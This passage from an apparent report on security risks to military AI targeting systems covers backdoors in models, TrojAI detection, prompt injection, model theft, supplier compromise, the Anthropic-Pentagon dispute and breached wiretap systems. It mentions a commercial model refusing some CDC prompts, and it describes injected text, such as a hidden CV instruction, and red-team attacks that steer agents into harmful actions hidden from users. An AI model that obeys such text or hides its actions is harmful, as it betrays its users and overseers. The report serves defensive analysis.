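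A digital signature, which reveals whether anyone has altered a file, solves part of the problem. It can prove that the model on a base in Qatar is the one its maker signed, but not that the model was sound at the time, so the question of how far to trust suppliers and their updates remains. The signature also doesn't cover converted versions of the model. A model often has to be compressed to run on a drone, which produces a different file with slightly different behaviour, and Smith and Ingram list this step as another point of exposure. Tests of only the full-size model would not cover the file that the drone runs.

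In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in AI models. Research teams received models and had to find out which ones had hidden backdoors. In the programme's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. In weight analysis, software compares the statistics of a model's numbers, or weights, with those of models known to be clean. This is fast and works well on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor disappear among the many weights. In trigger inversion, software searches for an input that would make the model misbehave. This takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

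Neither approach scales to the largest language models. A ten-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^47 possible forms, so a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and a trigger might be an idea or a turn in a conversation rather than a phrase. Reese and colleagues write that this makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for such models. Techniques that worked on images also needed much more development before they worked on text.

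The teams could weaken a backdoor once they found it, but they could not be sure of removing it without damaging the model's normal performance. They also found that models develop similar flaws on their own. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass, for example, may treat the grass as part of the cow, and an enemy can exploit that flaw just as well as a planted one. An investigator who finds such a flaw in a targeting model may therefore be unable to tell whether someone put it there, which would make it harder for a military to decide whether it had been attacked.

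*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report written for the US Air Force, recommended that testers attack the AI component itself as well as run the usual cybersecurity checks. It also called strong conventional security the first line of defence against many, probably most, attacks on AI. That is sensible, since an attacker who can't reach the model file can't alter it. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who already have access to a network will often find it more practical to tamper with the AI than to create inputs mathematically designed to fool it.

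### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the question is about as a single stream of text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, and the model wrongly treats that text as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the software to approve it, and the software may follow that instruction.

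The title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, such as a box for a name, and the database runs it. This caused many breaches for years. Programmers then learned to send commands and data separately, so that the database can't confuse them, and the attack is now rare. They can't separate the two this way in a language model, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and a command and a quotation are both just text. David C concludes that there is a good chance that programmers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

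In the same month, OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025), and compared it to scams on the web.

Instructions hidden in documents may be a risk for two MSS functions: Maven Threads, which works with uploaded documents, and Maven Agent Studio, whose assistants also have tools, according to CSIS. Most documents in an office come from colleagues, but much of what a targeting platform takes in comes from the enemy, such as intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts. An enemy officer who suspects that the Americans will feed a document to a language model could hide instructions for the model in it. At the least, these might cause the model to leave something out of a summary.

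An assistant with tools could do more damage. David C advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use all its tools. It follows that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text, a rule David C takes from an online exchange between two programmers. In targeting, an assistant reading an enemy document should therefore have the enemy's privileges on the platform, which means none. It could summarise the document for an analyst, but it should not be able to search other files, change a target list or send anything out. The MSS feature that passes approved intelligence to partner networks is a natural place to apply the rule. CSIS mentions a language model there only as part of a library of disclosure policies, which is much safer than letting it decide what to release.

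Several groups have measured how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, each acting as an assistant with tools, writing code or operating a computer. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model do something harmful and not mention it in its answer to the user. In one scenario, an assistant was sorting email and the attacker wanted the user to miss an important deadline.

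Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded overall, ranging from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Palantir can swap one company's language model for another's in MSS. Doing so removes weaknesses specific to the old model, but an attack that works across families could still work on the new one.

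The 0.5 percent rate applies to a single attempt. If each attempt were independent, 200 of them would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the competitors had advantages that a real enemy would lack. They could see the conversation their text would go into, they knew which action they were trying to cause, and they could watch the result and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on what a single exchange can do, and say that the figures don't show how often attacks succeed in the real world. Someone who plants text in a captured notebook never finds out how the model responded, but planting text in a thousand notebooks takes little effort.

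Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, which withstood every attack in 129 scenarios where it was operating a web browser. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. A model like this is much safer to expose to hostile documents than models from a year before, but these results don't show that the problem is gone. A model with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would still get through 129 independent scenarios without a failure about one time in 20.

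Results also depend on how the text arrives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks that came directly through chat, and more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Hostile text reaches an intelligence platform through outside content. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), a set of tests covering several families of models, about 20 percent of attacks on AI assistants succeeded when another AI model judged the outcome, and 15 percent when a fixed rule did. The lowest success rate, 3.2 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, and *INFUSE* warns against treating it as evidence of robustness. The competition and *INFUSE* used different tasks and different definitions of success, so the gap between 3 and 20 percent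 is little evidence of whether the problem is getting worse.

David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection in products that use generative AI. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw that could have let documents cause Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, to leak data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attempts increasingly resemble the persuasion that con artists use on people. There is no public report of a successful injection against a military platform.

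Filters that look for known bad phrases are a weak defence, because an attacker can reword a request in many ways, and a plausible story contains even fewer phrases for a filter to catch. David C prefers to have ordinary software enforce fixed limits on what the system can do, and to keep detailed logs. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed requests to a tool may be the first sign of an attack.

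These limits reduce the harm, but they also make an assistant less useful, since part of its value is that it can read everything and act on it. The US Army faces the same trade-off in its network defence. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Army was looking for AI agents that would read feeds from its network sensors and act against intruders automatically. An Army official worried that the agents could "inadvertently increase our attack surface".

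### Theft of the model

Stealing a model breaches confidentiality, like the thefts of data in earlier cases, but a stolen model can also help with the other attacks. RAND doubted that attackers could hide objects from military AI mainly because they would have to know so much about the model. A copy would let them learn it. The launcher's crew could photograph the launcher under ten kinds of netting and run the pictures through the model until it failed to detect the launcher, without the Americans knowing. Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to assess how leaked knowledge of its models would affect attacks, and that advice matters more as more people handle the models.

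An intruder may steal a model by copying its file. Someone who can only use the model may be able to ask it many questions and build an imitation from the answers, which researchers call model extraction. Another technique, model inversion, targets the training data. Smith and Ingram reproduce results from experiments in which researchers recovered recognisable faces from face-recognition models. A model trained on classified satellite pictures might likewise reveal what was in them or which places the satellites had photographed.

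Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, said at a conference in 2019 that a model trained on classified data needs protection at the highest classification of that data. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) also reports his estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research money went to weaknesses of this kind, though spending has presumably grown since then. His advice about classification is still sound, and it applies to the models that the Pentagon wants to train on classified data in government-owned centres.

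Protecting a model that stays in a few guarded data centres is similar to protecting any other secret file. Administrators can restrict who copies it, encrypt it, and limit how many questions one account may ask. Protection is harder when the model is deployed in the field. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link carries its model on board, and some drones come down in enemy-held territory. Russian hackers gained a working entry point from captured Ukrainian tablets, and they might similarly get a working model from a captured drone. Encryption can help, but the drone must be able to decrypt the model to use it.

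An adversary may not need to steal a military language model to learn how to attack it. MSS has run on versions of commercial products, and anyone can open an account with ChatGPT or Grok and study how it responds to hostile text. The military's version may have different instructions and safeguards. But Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that carried over from one company's models to another's, so what an attacker learns from the public version probably applies in part to the classified one.

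There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a model from an AI targeting system. Copying a model leaves the original in place and working, so a theft could easily go unnoticed.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Published counts of attacks on AI are a poor guide to how often enemies carry them out. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, cites one analysis that recorded 500 attacks, just over half of them on models and about a third on data, and another that counted 89 real-world scenarios. According to the review, many attacks go unreported. The databases also mix attacks with other problems. One entry reproduced in the review describes a defect that involved no attack, in which a program rated a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country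 named in it.

DARPA says that attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. A sticker that fools a model in a sharp photograph taken from ten metres may fail in a grainy one taken from five kilometres up, in rain and at an unexpected angle.

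This criticism is strongest for misleading objects and weaker for the other four weaknesses. Weather, distance and camera angle can spoil a pattern on a launcher, but a sentence in a document reaches a language model exactly as its writer typed it. A tampered file also stays the same wherever someone loads it. In these cases, attacks are harder in the field than in the laboratory mainly because the attacker has to get the text or file to the right place and guess what the system will do with it. A good spy agency can overcome these obstacles.

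In March 2025, DARPA launched a programme called SABER to measure how vulnerable military AI systems are, rather than guess. It planned to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses, and have it attack AI-equipped vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer in charge, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the moment when the system calls the model. The schedule allowed nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, then a similar round with drones.

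The answers will take a while. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026 for software and field tests, so its work should run into 2028. By then, if the Pentagon keeps to its plan, MSS will have been a permanent part of its budget for well over a year.

SABER will also leave a large gap because it excludes language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) limits the programme to models that classify or detect things. Bastian reasoned that industry was already testing language models and neglecting the older kinds. That division of labour is reasonable up to a point, but industry mostly tests what its customers do, so the published prompt-injection results come from shopping, email, web browsing and writing code. None of them shows what happens when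 an assistant with access to military tools reads a captured enemy document.

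## Could a supplier be the way in?

An outsider who wants to alter an AI model first needs access to it. Staff at the company that makes the model already have access, and the customer installs what they send. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one of those employees, or takes over their account, may not have to break into the customer's network.

Suppliers also attract intruders because one supplier often serves thousands of customers, and its defences may be weaker than a defence ministry's. Security teams tend to look less closely at software from a company they pay to be inside their network. The Maven Smart System (MSS) depends on several outside companies, and the Army's NGC2 platform runs third-party apps. An intruder can pick the weakest of these companies, though the damage depends on how much of the platform that company can reach.

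### SolarWinds

Russian hackers reached the US government through a supplier in 2020. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to those networks to work. Hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had entered SolarWinds' systems by September 2019. That autumn they made a harmless change to Orion, apparently as a trial run. In February 2020 they began adding a backdoor.

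The attackers hid a program on the machine that assembled SolarWinds' Orion software. During each new build, the program swapped one file for a doctored copy, then put the original back. The source code that SolarWinds' programmers worked on was unchanged, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished update, and customers' computers accepted it.

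About 18,000 customers installed an infected version. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks on each network and checked for security researchers' tools, which helped it get through testing. The hackers then concentrated on a smaller group, which the White House put in February 2021 at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December 2020, roughly nine months after the first infected update went out. One early clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account.

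The signature on the update was genuine and correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds. Customers who installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, gave the hackers a way in.

Isolation from the internet gives a classified network a partial defence against this kind of attack. The Orion backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet, which it could not have done from an isolated network. The Energy Department, one of the victims, reported that the malware had reached only its business networks, not its national security work. Isolation does less against sabotage, because a vision model altered to overlook one type of launcher would not need to contact anybody. There is no public report of such an attack through Palantir or any other supplier to MSS.

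### Engineers in China

A supplier's ordinary staff can also give an adversary access. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Pentagon rules allowed only US citizens and permanent residents to handle the sensitive data on those systems, so Microsoft had the engineers explain what needed doing to Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts," who entered the commands. The data were unclassified, but some directly supported military operations.

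The escorts were supposed to stop anything harmful, but many knew much less about the software than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers because they could not really tell whether a command was malicious.

ProPublica did not report that any engineer had abused the arrangement. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort system to the government. ProPublica later found that Microsoft had not mentioned engineers in China in the security plan it gave the Pentagon.

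Three days after the first article, Microsoft said that its teams in China would no longer support the Pentagon's cloud. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered a review. In August he sent the company a formal letter of concern and announced an outside audit, along with an investigation into whether the engineers had left anything in the code. In December 2025 the annual defense law banned access from China and a few other adversary countries.

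The SVR had to hack SolarWinds, but China's intelligence services could have approached an engineer directly, since Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The ban removes that option. It does less about escorts who don't understand the commands they enter. Those escorts would be just as unable to stop an engineer in another country whom a spy agency had bribed.

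### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The SolarWinds and Microsoft cases worried people because an outsider might act through a company that meant no harm. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon suspected the supplier itself.

In autumn 2025, when MSS still ran on Claude, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal decisions followed within days and relied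 on two different procurement laws. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online database of court cases.

The lawsuits mix three questions: whether the supplier means harm, whether its terms limit what the customer may do, and whether an outsider could act through the supplier. The SolarWinds attack involved only the third. Most of the argument about Anthropic has been about the company's motives and its terms.

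*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the facts. It describes the four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael made the Pentagon's case. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour during a military operation, if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He warned that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

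Michael's evidence of hostility was mostly about the negotiations. He objected to the contract terms and to Anthropic's statements in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

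Two Anthropic executives answered the technical claims in sworn declarations, stating that the company has no access to a model after handing it over to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Anthropic can't see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change with use, so it cannot drift. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud provider test before the Pentagon approves it. The two restrictions on use exist only in the contract. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

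This account fits how language models generally work. A company can't edit a model file on a computer it has no connection to. The public usually uses Claude or ChatGPT on the maker's computers, where the maker can change the model overnight, and some of the Pentagon's worry may have come from that more familiar arrangement. The executives had an obvious interest in giving this account, but the government had months to contradict them, and its lawyers offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

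### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so.

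The government's conduct weakened its case. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. It would be odd to force a company to keep supplying software if the government suspected it of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Several agencies later worked with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

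Lin's answer to the government's remaining technical argument was stronger legally than technically. The government argued that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden vulnerability planted by Anthropic. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model on the tasks it has in mind, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss anything. Some relevant evidence did exist, because the TrojAI researchers had already found that their methods for detecting backdoors did not scale to the largest language models. But if the government had cited that finding, the same concern would have applied equally to OpenAI and xAI, whose models replaced Claude.

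The ruling's critics worried more about control than about hidden code. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, also filed a brief for the government in the other case. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the maker of a crucial AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander could reasonably worry about this even if Anthropic were well-meaning.

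### The appeals court ruling

Anthropic's other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. On 25 September the court ruled against the company two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

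The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Katsas held that this definition requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but Bot Mutiny quotes his opinion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Katsas did not need to find a remote off-switch either. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will eventually want the next version, with whatever behaviour Anthropic has trained into it.

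This argument has some merit. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Those refusals came with the product and did not require anyone at Anthropic to intervene. A well-meant refusal in battle leaves a soldier no better off than a malicious one. However, the Pentagon's tests should catch a model that refuses routine military tasks much more easily than one with a hidden backdoor.

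At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had also stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to be cautious about language models in general, but it gives the Pentagon no reason to prefer one maker to another.

Both rulings can be right because they interpret different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Her decision set aside one designation, but the other remains in force.

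Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she took it to mean similarly deliberate subversion and deception. On her reading, a contractor that openly states its restrictions and honestly enforces them is not a supply-chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of her position and probably a typo for "did not".) Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had told the lawyers in May that she could see no evidence of maliciousness and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

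On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

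### Motives, terms and outsiders

There is little evidence that Anthropic meant harm. Michael asserted that it did, but Lin found nothing to support the claim and Henderson saw no evidence for it. The appeals court majority upheld the designation without relying on the claim.

The parties agree that Anthropic's terms limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, but disagree about whether such a limit is a security risk. No test of the software could settle that. The limit was also weaker in practice than the security argument suggests. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. If it had, it could have gone to court or declined to supply the next version, but it couldn't have stopped an operation under way.

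Neither court examined in any depth whether an outsider could act through Anthropic. They had little reason to, since the government's complaint was about the company and not about people who might hack it. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does contain a few relevant facts. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions", and the government did not claim that it had found any wrongdoing. This is mildly reassuring, but a clearance mainly shows that a company's people and premises meet the rules, and SolarWinds' customers also had reasons to trust it.

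Anthropic has said, in a different context, that its staff can't reach a model on a classified network. If so, a hacker who took over their accounts couldn't reach it either, and so couldn't suddenly interfere with it in the middle of a battle. But the hacker could alter the next model before Anthropic delivers it, perhaps in a way that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

A static model can also change if someone else replaces or alters the file. After Anthropic delivers a model, a contractor such as Palantir and a cloud host handle it, and someone with the right access at either company could tamper with it. The declarations show what Anthropic's own staff could do but not what the cloud host's staff could do. The escort arrangement at Microsoft is a reason to examine the host's access too.

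Replacing Claude makes the Pentagon safer from outsiders only if the new model makers protect their systems better than Anthropic did. The government has not published a comparison of the companies' security.

### Relying on one model maker

The dispute did expose a practical weakness. MSS had relied on one company's language model, Claude, and a contract disagreement led the Pentagon to order its removal within 180 days, while US forces were at war with Iran. An enemy would have wanted to cause such a disruption. Palantir has an interest in saying that the switch had no operational impact, but if that is true, MSS depended on Claude less than it seemed.

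The Pentagon's stated remedy is to use several model makers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department. Having several helps if one drops out, but it also gives intruders more companies whose staff, computers and training data they could target.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that each model maker has a 5 percent chance per year of dropping out, whether through a dispute, a takeover or a security scare, and a 2 percent chance per year that an outsider tampers with its model. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its only model. With four independent suppliers, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is about 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one model has been tampered with rises from 2 percent to nearly 8 percent.

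The 8 percent figure overstates the danger in one respect, because a compromised model that handles a quarter of the work can do less harm than one that handles all of it. Using several models also lets analysts compare their output. If two models summarise the same intercepted messages and only one summary mentions a launcher, an analyst has a reason to read the originals. Running both models roughly doubles the computing needed, and summaries often differ for innocent reasons, so analysts might soon learn to ignore the disagreements. Comparison would work best for narrow questions with short answers.

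The suppliers are not fully independent either. Model makers train on much of the same public text, and several rent computers from the same few cloud companies. In the Gray Swan competition, some prompt injections worked on models from several makers. A poisoned website or a break-in at a cloud host could therefore affect more than one model at once.

The Pentagon would also have to do more vetting. If vetting each new company took 18 months, as it did for Anthropic, the Pentagon would need many more investigators or quicker checks. Vetting also continues after a company is approved, because model makers release new versions every few months and someone has to test each one.

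Even with several model makers, MSS depends on Palantir, whose software connects each language model to the rest of the platform. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, but replacing MSS itself would take far longer. An intruder who wanted lasting access would probably gain more by compromising Palantir or a cloud host than any one model maker.

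## What happened to the wiretap systems that governments required?

Palantir and the cloud hosts can get into the Maven Smart System because they need access to run it. Phone companies can access their customers' calls for the same reason, but many governments also require them to let the police listen. Engineers therefore build wiretap systems into phone networks for authorised people only. In four known cases, outsiders got into one of these systems or the records around it.

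### How a legal wiretap works

A *lawful access mechanism* is a built-in way for authorities to obtain communications under a legal order. The wiretap interface in a phone network is a common example. An investigator takes a court order to the phone company, where an employee enters the target's phone number into management software. The switch (the computer that connects calls) then copies every call on that number to a line the police control, without the callers noticing.

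Investigators often want to know only who called whom. In the United States, a *pen register* logs the numbers a phone dials, and a *trap and trace* device logs the numbers that call it. Neither records what anyone says, and judges approve both on much weaker grounds than they require for a wiretap.

The American duty to provide all this comes from the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, known as CALEA, which became law on 25 October 1994. Police had once been able to attach equipment to the wire leading to a suspect's house, but digital switches and mobile phones were making that harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, Congress wanted to preserve electronic surveillance as the technology changed. Under CALEA, a phone company must be able to pick out one customer's communications quickly and pass them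 to the government "to the exclusion of any other communications". It must do so unobtrusively. If a company can't carry out a court order because it lacks the equipment, a judge may fine it up to $10,000 a day, according to the FCC's *Consumer Guide*. (The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator.)

The FCC later extended the law to broadband companies and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. Its *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* gave them until 14 May 2007 to comply.

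CALEA has two limits that matter for security. The police can't switch on a tap themselves, because a company employee has to do it, and companies don't have to decrypt messages that customers encrypted on their own. But the law still leaves each network with a function that can secretly copy any customer's calls and a list of the people whose calls it is copying, both of which a spy would like to have. The company doesn't always hold the list itself, because the FCC allows companies to outsource the work to a "trusted third party".

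### Vodafone Greece

On 10 March 2005 the head of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile company, told the prime minister's office that someone was tapping the prime minister's phone. The taps covered about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister's wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval and ministry staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

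The fullest account is *The Athens Affair*, which the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007 after reading hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the switches, had included the wiretap function in a software upgrade that Vodafone installed in early 2003. Vodafone had not bought the separate management software its staff needed to start and record taps, so no one at the company used the function.

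In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders planted software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. The software directly operated the exchanges' wiretapping function. When a targeted phone made or received a call, the network sent a copy of the call to one of at least 14 prepaid mobile phones that the intruders had registered over the summer.

A phone company can normally catch an illegal tap by comparing active taps with the orders it has received. Vodafone had no record of orders, and the planted software hid its taps anyway. The Greek decree setting out procedures for legal wiretaps did not take effect until 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone's chief executive went to the prime minister's office.

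The intruders gave themselves away by accident when an update to their software on 24 January 2005 stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's investigators looked through stored copies of the switch's memory and found the list of tapped numbers and a hidden program equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. They told Vodafone on 4 March, nearly seven months after the taps began.

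Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. Its chief executive ordered technicians to remove the software at once, and Prevelakis and Spinellis think this almost certainly warned the intruders before police could trace the prepaid phones. Their timeline suggests the warning may have come earlier, since it lists no calls from those phones after 4 March, three days before technicians isolated the software. That July, a routine upgrade wiped records of who had logged in to manage the exchanges. Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' book for the building where the fatal update had taken place, because it kept such books for only six months. The exchanges had kept their activity logs for only five days, to leave room for billing data. In December 2006 a Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

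Nobody has established who was behind the taps. An insider's help would have made the early steps easier, but there is no conclusive evidence that the intruders had any. A company in Athens had written much of the switch software for Ericsson, so many local programmers had the necessary skills. Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, was found hanged the day before the chief executive reported the taps, but no investigator has shown a link between his death and the taps. Nobody has found a recording either, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders listened to.

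Suspicion later fell on the United States. In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy, whom The Intercept (2015) identified as a CIA official. The warrant reportedly followed a check of sales records. Greek Reporter (2015) cited claims that the man had bought four mobile phones in the port of Piraeus in June 2004 and that three of them were used as prepaid phones in the tapping. According to Statewatch's *GREECE*, a prosecutor later proposed that he stand trial on spying charges, but his whereabouts were unknown. If the purchases happened as reported, they are good evidence of some American involvement, but they don't show who wrote the software or who in Washington approved it. No court has tested the evidence about the purchases in public.

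### Google's record of surveillance orders

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems. It said they had stolen some of its intellectual property and that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The same campaign hit more than 30 companies. Google did not mention any records of American surveillance.

More than three years later, in May 2013, the *Washington Post* reported that the hackers had also reached a database holding years of information about people under US surveillance, including the court orders that authorised it, according to current and former officials (reprinted in The Japan Times, 2013). iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* reported that some of the orders came under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs surveillance of suspected spies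 and terrorists. The officials believed that China wanted to find out which of its agents the Americans had identified.

Google kept this database to track the surveillance orders that courts sent it, not to satisfy CALEA, which does not apply to email. Any company that answers many surveillance orders will end up with a similar database, whether or not a law makes it install a wiretap interface.

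The evidence is thinner than in Greece. Google detected the break-in in December 2009 but never said publicly how long the hackers had been inside or whether they had opened the database. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* noted that it was unclear how much they had learned. The account of their motive comes from unnamed officials, who may have inferred it from where the hackers went. Dave Aucsmith, a Microsoft executive, seemed to confirm it when he said that attackers were looking for accounts under surveillance orders, but he then explained that he had spoken imprecisely and was not describing any Microsoft finding.

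The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in January 2010 that the hackers had got into Gmail accounts through a system Google had built to answer warrants. Google did not confirm this. The officials who spoke in 2013 described hackers reading a list of orders, which is different from using the warrant system to open people's mail.

### Salt Typhoon

People often blur the same distinction when they talk about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the group had broken into several American telecoms companies and might have had access for months to their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. Many commentators concluded that China had broken in through the wiretap access that CALEA requires.

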